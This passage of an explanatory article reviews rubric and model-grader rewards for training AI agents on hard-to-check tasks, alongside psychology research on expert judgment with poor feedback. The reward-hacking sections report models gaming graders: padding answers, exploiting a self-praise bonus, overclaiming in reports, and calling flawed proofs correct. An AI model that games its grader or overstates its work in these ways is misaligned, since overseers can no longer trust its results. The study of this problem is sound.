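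GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the main HealthBench tests, so a model that had only learned how to get high scores from this grader would have done well in both. That can't explain the whole gain, because rubric training also beat training on plain ratings by up to 7% on GPQA, which has an answer key. But GPQA is multiple choice, so that result is weak evidence about writing.

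### How a padded memo can win

Suppose a city council wants a short memo on whether to charge for parking in the centre. A rubric with Gunjal and colleagues' weights might have four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Short memo | Padded memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends for or against the charge | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates yearly revenue and cites a source | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses the effect on local shops | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
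| Mentions an alternative, such as better buses | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 2.4/2.7 = 0.89 | 2.7/2.7 = 1.00 |

The short, one-page memo has the right figures, while the padded, six-page memo gives one month's revenue as the yearly total. The council would be better off with the short memo, but the padded one gets a perfect score on the rubric.

The small difference in scores can have a large effect on training. GRPO, a common training method, takes several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If these two memos were the only answers, the padded one would get +1 and the short one −1, however close their scores were.

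Adding a fifth criterion, that the memo contain no false figures, could reverse the result. If that criterion had a weight of 0.9, the short memo would score 0.92. The padded memo would score 0.75 if the grader detected its false figure, but still 1.00 if it didn't. A worse answer can therefore win because the rubric omits a criterion or the grader misapplies one.

### Multiple choice and reference texts

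Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, trained a model mostly on multiple-choice questions that a program could check. They took about 20,000 prompts from existing preference data, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The model had to reason about which response was better and answer A or B, and the program compared its choice with the recorded preference. Training only on these questions made the model's own replies much shorter, so the researchers added a small amount of training with a reward model.

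A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters then averaged 40.76 on seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and instruction following, compared with 37.47 after training with a reward model alone. Two benchmarks account for nearly three-quarters of this 3.29-point gain. The gain was 2.30 points for a smaller reasoning model and only 0.50 for a model without reasoning training.

The program can check the letter perfectly, but the letter only records which response someone or something preferred. If those choices reward confident writing over sound analysis, the model learns to prefer confident writing too. The model also gets more practice choosing between answers than writing them, which may be why its replies became so short.

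Reference texts can be used to compute rewards during training without a grading model. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had a language model prepare the checks in advance. The model listed the main points of each reference, with keywords for each point, and wrote short programs to check features such as length and formatting. The reward was the average of a content score and a style score.

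The content score depends on which keywords an answer contains and on their order. If the reference mentions "parking charge", "revenue" and "local shops" in that order, an answer that mentions the shops first gets two-thirds of the credit for that point. The score uses the best match among three references, which allows some variation.

On five open-ended benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 39.8 after this training, compared with 37.3 using a reward model and 37.2 using a rubric grader. Training it to imitate the references gave 36.3 with the same 10,000 examples and 38.5 with 100,000, so imitating more references could produce much of the same gain.

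Keyword matching can give the same credit to "the charge would ruin local shops" and "the charge would not affect local shops". It may also give a low score to a well-argued memo in favour of better buses if the reference recommends a parking charge.

### Scoring code without running it

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score a coding agent's work without running the code. The model takes the full record of an attempt and predicts whether the agent fixed the problem. The score is the model's probability for "yes" divided by its combined probability for "yes" and "no".

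When this model chose the best of 32 attempts by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Max, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. The best method that used generated tests to choose reached 67.6%. The researchers also used the model's scores as rewards to train a smaller agent.

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
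| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| A poorly calibrated grader | 12.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward gave 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. An attempt that passed the tests got 1 plus the model's score, while a finished attempt that failed got only the model's score, so a passing attempt never got a lower reward than a failing one. The model's score mainly ranked attempts with the same test result, which tests alone can't do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, also reports a case in which combining rubric rewards with automatic checks worked better than either alone.

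A poor grader can ruin training, as the last row of the table shows. Shum and colleagues found that two early graders were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. But training collapsed with one of them, which had about three times the calibration error of the other and was worse at separating successes from failures. A grader can be good at picking the best attempt and still be bad for training because training uses the score of every attempt, not just the top one.

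SWE-RM still depends on tests, because it was trained on attempts that tests had labelled as successes or failures. Weak tests could therefore lead it to accept wrong patches. Training a similar grader for market analyses would require thousands of analyses that someone had already judged.

### A grader of proofs and a check on the grader

The most complete attempt to build a missing check is DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and grades mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had experts score model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a grader to describe a proof's faults and predict the expert's score.

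A grader could earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while citing a fault that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the grader's written criticism, and trained a second grader to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. Adding this judgment to the reward raised the average quality of the criticism, as measured by the second grader, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the predicted scores less accurate.

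They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Without this training, the writer tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. The reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ the writer's own score, and $m$ the quality of the writer's criticism. The table assumes that the criticism is perfect whenever the writer's score is right.

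| Proof | Writer's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | Minor gaps | 0.62 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

An agent scores higher for admitting a fatal flaw than for hiding it, and higher still for fixing it. A grader that rewards a convincing final report creates the opposite incentive.

As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the grader has to improve as well. Shao and colleagues had the grader read each new proof many times, and ran further checks on every fault it reported. If enough of the readings that gave the lowest score passed those checks, the proof got that score. If no reading found a real fault, the proof counted as complete. Experts could score the unclear cases, or the researchers could discard them. The next grader was then trained on these labels. In the last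 two rounds, the procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

Repeated reading helps because confirming a fault is easier than finding it. But more readings won't help if the model can't recognise a kind of gap.

The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded both results. The system needed a lot of computing to achieve them. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 readings of each, then revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 readings or 16 rounds had passed.

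Proofs suit this method especially well because their faults are usually specific gaps that someone else can confirm. But a market analysis can cover the wrong competitors without containing any statement that a second grader could confirm is false.

### Learning the grader's mistakes

The main objection to all these methods is that a model trained against a grader also learns the grader's mistakes. An imperfect checker limits how much an agent can gain by retrying, but training can make the problem worse, because each wrong answer the grader accepts makes the model more likely to produce similar ones.

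Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether graders give credit wrongly during training. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they asked three leading models to judge the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

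| Grader in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the reward kept rising while the three judges' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the model trained on medical questions reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When the grader wrongly gave credit, the answer had typically met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or only mentioned the right topic.

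Even correct grading didn't guarantee better answers. When the three judges used the rubrics, they preferred the model trained on medical questions with the strong grader over the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something in the answer, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

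The judges in this study were also models, so they may share some of the graders' blind spots, though they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) controlled the cause of reward hacking by deliberately giving answers a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as praising themselves or using certain words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups, by step 68 in one case and only around step 478 in another. On HealthBench, an untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without the bonus scored 47.4, and a model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1. The bonus was large (0.5 on a scale where a score above 0.5 counted as success), so ordinary biases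 may do less damage.

### Fresh rubrics, stronger graders and human audits

One proposed fix is to change the rubric before the model learns to exploit it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. A stronger grader that was not used in training scored the results.

Dropout slowed an 8-billion-parameter model's decline on science questions but didn't stop it. Without dropout, the model's score peaked at 67.5 and then fell by 21.5 points. With half the criteria randomly left out, it peaked at 69.8 and fell by 16.4. On medical questions, dropout helped by only two points late in training. Stopping near step 200 would have preserved more quality than dropout did, but nothing in the training reward showed that the peak had passed. Dropout also can't add a criterion that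 nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in rubrics before training begins.

A stronger grader helps more. In Mahmoud and colleagues' results, it reduced the loss of overall quality on a seven-point scale from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But training with a stronger grader is expensive because every answer needs a grade. Yang and colleagues' stronger grader cost 20 times as much as the one they trained with, so they used it only for periodic tests.

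Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without a stronger grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model absorbed the rubric, and was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three judges' scores. This can show that further training has stopped helping, but not whether the rubric was good.

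People can audit a grader without reading everything it grades. An expert who checked 100 newly credited criteria could easily tell an error rate of 39% from one of 65%. But this audit would miss the padded memo, because the memo meets all four criteria. To catch it, auditors would have to compare whole answers without looking at the rubric, and repeat the comparison as training went on. For a market analysis, they would also need enough expertise to notice a poor choice of competitors. Audits therefore reduce the amount of human judgment needed but don't replace it.

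### From single replies to long agent tasks

There is less evidence that these methods improve agents' performance on long tasks. Gunjal and colleagues left such tasks for future work, and the 2026 experiments on exploitation and dropout also trained models on single replies. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding agents using rubrics guided by subject-matter experts. In the 2026 office training that improved an agent's software engineering, a program checked the results, so that training didn't test model graders.

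SWE-RM is more direct evidence, because its agents worked through many steps and improved on several benchmarks. But those benchmarks covered coding and command-line tasks, and the grader's training data was labelled using tests. The gains show that a model's score can be a useful reward for a long task, but they don't show that this works for tasks that never had an automatic check.

Long tasks also give the grader much more to read. A version of SWE-RM that could read 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of attempts, while one that could read 128,000 could score 99.5%. A grader could use less compute by reading only the final report, but training against it could reward overclaiming as well as padding.

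## What does research on human experts with poor feedback suggest?

Rubrics, model graders and audits all ultimately depend on a person who can tell good work from bad, but that person may also have learned the job with little feedback. A consultant can write market analyses for 20 years without finding out how many were right. Psychologists have studied such professions since the 1950s. Their results suggest how an agent might perform with little feedback, and how far to trust the experts who grade its work.

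### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often very good. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they agreed on most points. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the person has learned. Skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues to what is happening or will happen next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them.

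Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified a range of cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. Stock traders don't meet the first condition. If public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so traders have little to learn, however long they practise.

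Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has this skill. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even if the information is weak. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

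Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of work. Kahneman and Klein list the professions in his review:

| Performance of experienced people | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
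| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors, college admissions officers, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

These groups differ in more than feedback, so the list can't show how much feedback alone matters. Experts in the first group more often judge things rather than people's behaviour, and their tasks tend to be more predictable and repetitive. Kahneman and Klein also think most professionals have real skill in only some of their tasks, which makes the mixed group less exceptional than it looks. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

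### Kind and wicked learning environments

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked if it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is a physician in an early 20th-century New York hospital who was famous for predicting typhoid. The physician felt patients' tongues before each prediction, and he was always right because his hands spread the infection from patient to patient.

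*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines kind and wicked environments by comparing the setting where people learn with the setting where they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

For example, a manager who hires people using a test never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed, so part of the evidence is missing. If new employees get excellent mentors, their success may make the test look better than it is. The pool of applicants may also change without the manager noticing.

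Random error alone doesn't make an environment wicked, even if it makes prediction very hard. A manager can average it out by hiring more people, but if they all have high scores, the manager still learns nothing about people with low scores.

People don't seem to notice reliably whether their feedback is useful. *Unable to Tell Kind from Wicked Environments* (2018) reports four experiments in which people were insensitive to how useful their feedback was. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, similarly argue that people rarely question the conditions in which they gained their experience.

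### Weather forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* compares their rain forecasts, reported by Murphy and Winkler in 1984, with physicians' estimates of the chance that a patient had pneumonia. The forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated, while the physicians were substantially overconfident. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time. Only about 15% of the patients to whom physicians gave a 90% chance of pneumonia had it, according to a book quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*.

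*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981) studied physicians as they treated patients at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they still responded sensibly to how strongly each symptom predicted it. As with some agents, their estimates carried useful information even though the stated probabilities were wrong.

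Fear of missing a case may explain some of the overestimation, though a cautious physician could treat patients at a lower probability without overstating that probability. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that most physicians acted once their estimate passed a threshold, but the threshold varied widely between physicians.

*Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, a companion paper by Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, suggests how the clinic's feedback misled its physicians. The paper found that they relied on chest x-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't x-ray every patient who had it. They learned which symptoms went with pneumonia in the patients they had x-rayed, and those symptoms were less accurate predictors than the ones associated with all pneumonia cases.

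Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia, 60 with a fever and 40 without. A physician x-rays everyone with a fever and only 10 of the others. Of the 70 cases the physician confirms, 60 (86%) have a fever, although the true share is 60%. The physician concludes that pneumonia without fever is rare, orders even fewer x-rays for patients without a fever, and becomes less likely to discover the mistake.

The 553 practitioners surveyed in 2018 and 2019 still overestimated the likelihood of disease. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* reports that attending physicians put the chance of pneumonia after a positive x-ray at 95%, while the evidence gave 46–65%. After a negative x-ray, they put it at 50%, compared with 10–19% in the evidence. However, the practitioners were judging written scenarios rather than real patients.

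Forecasting rain and diagnosing pneumonia differ in more than feedback, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of feedback. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that weather forecasters' accuracy depended much more on what they were forecasting than on who made the forecast. Plous also reports that people are most overconfident when their accuracy is near chance, and often underconfident when they are right more than 80% of the time. A harder task can therefore make people look more overconfident even if their feedback is equally good.

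Theory gives a reason to expect feedback to help. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show that someone whose probabilities are consistent with one another, and who learns each outcome before making the next estimate, will always expect to be calibrated. Without learning the outcomes, they will expect this only under further conditions. The result concerns only what the person expects, so they may still be poorly calibrated.

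Training can also improve calibration, but the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980), people who learned to state better-calibrated probabilities improved modestly on several related tasks but not on two others.

### Experience that does not bring accuracy

More information can raise confidence without improving judgment. Plous describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave a four-part case study of a troubled young man to a group of 32 clinical psychologists, psychology graduate students and undergraduates. After each part, they answered the same five-option multiple-choice questions about him. After the first part, they got 26% right and were 33% confident on average. Their confidence rose with each further part, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, and by the end more than 90% were overconfident.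 The psychologists did no better than the undergraduates.

Years of practice may not help much either. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) tracked 170 therapists for an average of almost five years, using questionnaires from 6,591 patients. As therapists gained experience, their results got very slightly worse on average, though some therapists improved and fewer patients left treatment early. Kahneman and Klein note that therapists can get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, but feedback on long-term ones is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. Poor long-term feedback could explain the lack of improvement, but Goldberg and colleagues didn't compare therapists who had different feedback.

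Kahneman and Klein describe research by Philip Tetlock in which experienced political experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at making long-term political forecasts. They conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to predict. If they are right, better feedback wouldn't have helped the experts.

Later work by Tetlock and others shows that people can improve at shorter-term forecasts. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of forecasting tournaments whose questions had definite answers, usually within months. Forecasters who received less than an hour of training in forecasting and probability had Brier scores 6–11% better than those of untrained forecasters. Every participant's forecasts were scored, so the difference measures the effect of training, not scoring. People who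 practised more also did better, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

### How professions cope without quick feedback

Apprenticeship lets beginners learn from cases they haven't seen. Researchers identified the neonatal nurses' cues and turned them into a training programme for new nurses, which spread widely. Kahneman and Klein don't say how much it improved babies' care. An apprentice can also inherit a teacher's mistakes, as anyone taught by the typhoid physician would have. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* simulates the same problem across a whole profession. If physicians miss certain cases of a disease, research on diagnosed patients will leave those cases out, and the next generation will be more likely to miss them too.

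A second opinion helps if the second person knows something the first does not. Stanford's *Missed diagnoses* describes David Chan and Matthew Gentzkow's analysis of more than four million potential pneumonia cases, which found that physicians' decisions differ partly because of skill, not only preferences. A second opinion could therefore help, but the analysis didn't test this. Two physicians who learned from the same incomplete set of x-rays might make the same mistake.

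Checklists can prevent known mistakes without anyone having to wait for an outcome. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7% after eight hospitals around the world adopted a surgical checklist. But in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant reduction in either across 101 hospitals. Both studies compared results before and after adoption, so other changes could have affected the results, and some hospitals may have used the checklists more carefully than others.

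A premortem is a way to find mistakes that aren't on any checklist. Before starting a project, team members imagine that it has failed disastrously and spend two minutes writing down why. Klein developed the method, and he and Kahneman recommend it because people think of more criticisms when told that a failure is certain. They give no evidence that projects using it succeed more often.

Audits collect results that individual professionals don't see. University of Utah's *Dr. Barbara Jones Awarded Grant from Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation* (2020) says that emergency physicians strongly want to know what happened to their patients but receive little or no consistent feedback. The grant was to develop a measure of how well they diagnose pneumonia. According to UCSF's *New Study Shows Feedback Lowers Overuse of CT Imaging*, giving emergency physicians feedback, especially by email or other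 digital tools, can reduce unnecessary CT scans. This is useful evidence for audits, but counting unnecessary scans measures how well physicians follow good practice more directly than how accurately they diagnose patients.

Simple formulas can also replace some expert judgments. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63 of the studies, about equal in 65 and less accurate in eight. Much of the advantage comes from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. But a formula normally requires many similar cases and a reliable measure of the outcome, which hard-to-check work lacks.

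One kind of formula can be built from an expert's past judgments alone, without data on whether they were correct. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula based on personality test scores to each of 29 clinicians' past judgments of whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's approach consistently.

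### How far the comparison with agents goes

Few authors have applied this research to AI. Shanteau discussed what his theory meant for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, applied Hogarth's terms to computer systems and argued that engineers should build kind systems, but the post is older than today's AI agents. Applying these findings to language-model agents is therefore an extrapolation.

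Agents' confidence resembles that of human experts fairly closely. Agents that read a finished patch were no better at predicting whether it was right than agents that had seen only the problem. Similarly, Oskamp's readers did not answer more accurately as they learned more about the patient. The causes may differ, but in both cases a detailed and coherent account is weak evidence of accuracy.

Proxies can also mislead people and agents. The physicians learned only from the x-rays they had chosen to order, much as agents learn only from the tests they choose to write. Goldberg's formulas suggest that a grader trained on people's judgments might be more consistent than those people, but it would still share any mistake they usually make.

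Poor feedback can also make experts less reliable graders of agents' work. If consultants never learn which of their recommendations worked, their approval of an agent's market analysis may show only that it resembles the analyses they are used to. Agreement among several consultants wouldn't prove the analysis correct, since they could all have learned the same habits.

A model can learn from records of far more cases than a consultant could see in a career. If those records include outcomes, it might find weak patterns that no individual would notice. But old market analyses mostly show how consultants write, and the published ones may leave out the failures. Like the manager who sees only successful candidates, a model trained on more of these analyses would still lack that information.

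Developers can also copy an agent and test it at a scale that would be impossible with a person. If an agent gives its forecasts a 70% chance of being right, developers could estimate its real success rate to within about 10 percentage points (one standard error) from 20 independent outcomes, and to within about one point from 2,000. Researchers could also give many copies the same client brief to see how much the recommendation varies. This would reveal inconsistency, but not an error that every copy makes, such as choosing the wrong competitors. They could test the agent on old markets with known results, but its training data may include those results.

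The research on human learning applies least well to agents after deployment. A physician who learns that a patient had pneumonia can remember the case, but an agent may learn nothing from a customer's complaint unless someone adds it to the agent's notes or training data. For such an agent, the developer's records matter more than its own experience. If developers hear only from customers who complain, their training data will have the same kind of gap as the physicians' x-rays.

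Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are probably most useful when applied to individual parts of a job, as in the table for a hypothetical market analysis.

| Part of the analysis | Are there reliable cues? | Does anyone learn whether it was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up regional sales | Yes | At once, by recalculating |
| Forecasting next quarter's demand | Often | Within months, if someone compares it with sales |
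| Choosing which competitors to study | Probably | Seldom, because many other things affect the result |
| Predicting a competitor's share price in five years | Hardly any | After five years, with luck playing a large part |

Better feedback could help most with the demand forecast and the choice of competitors. A client could record the forecast and score it later, as the forecasting tournaments did. The client could also ask a second analyst to list competitors before seeing the agent's list, so that the agent's choices don't influence the analyst's. Neither method would help much with predicting the share price, where the agent should give a very wide range or decline to predict.
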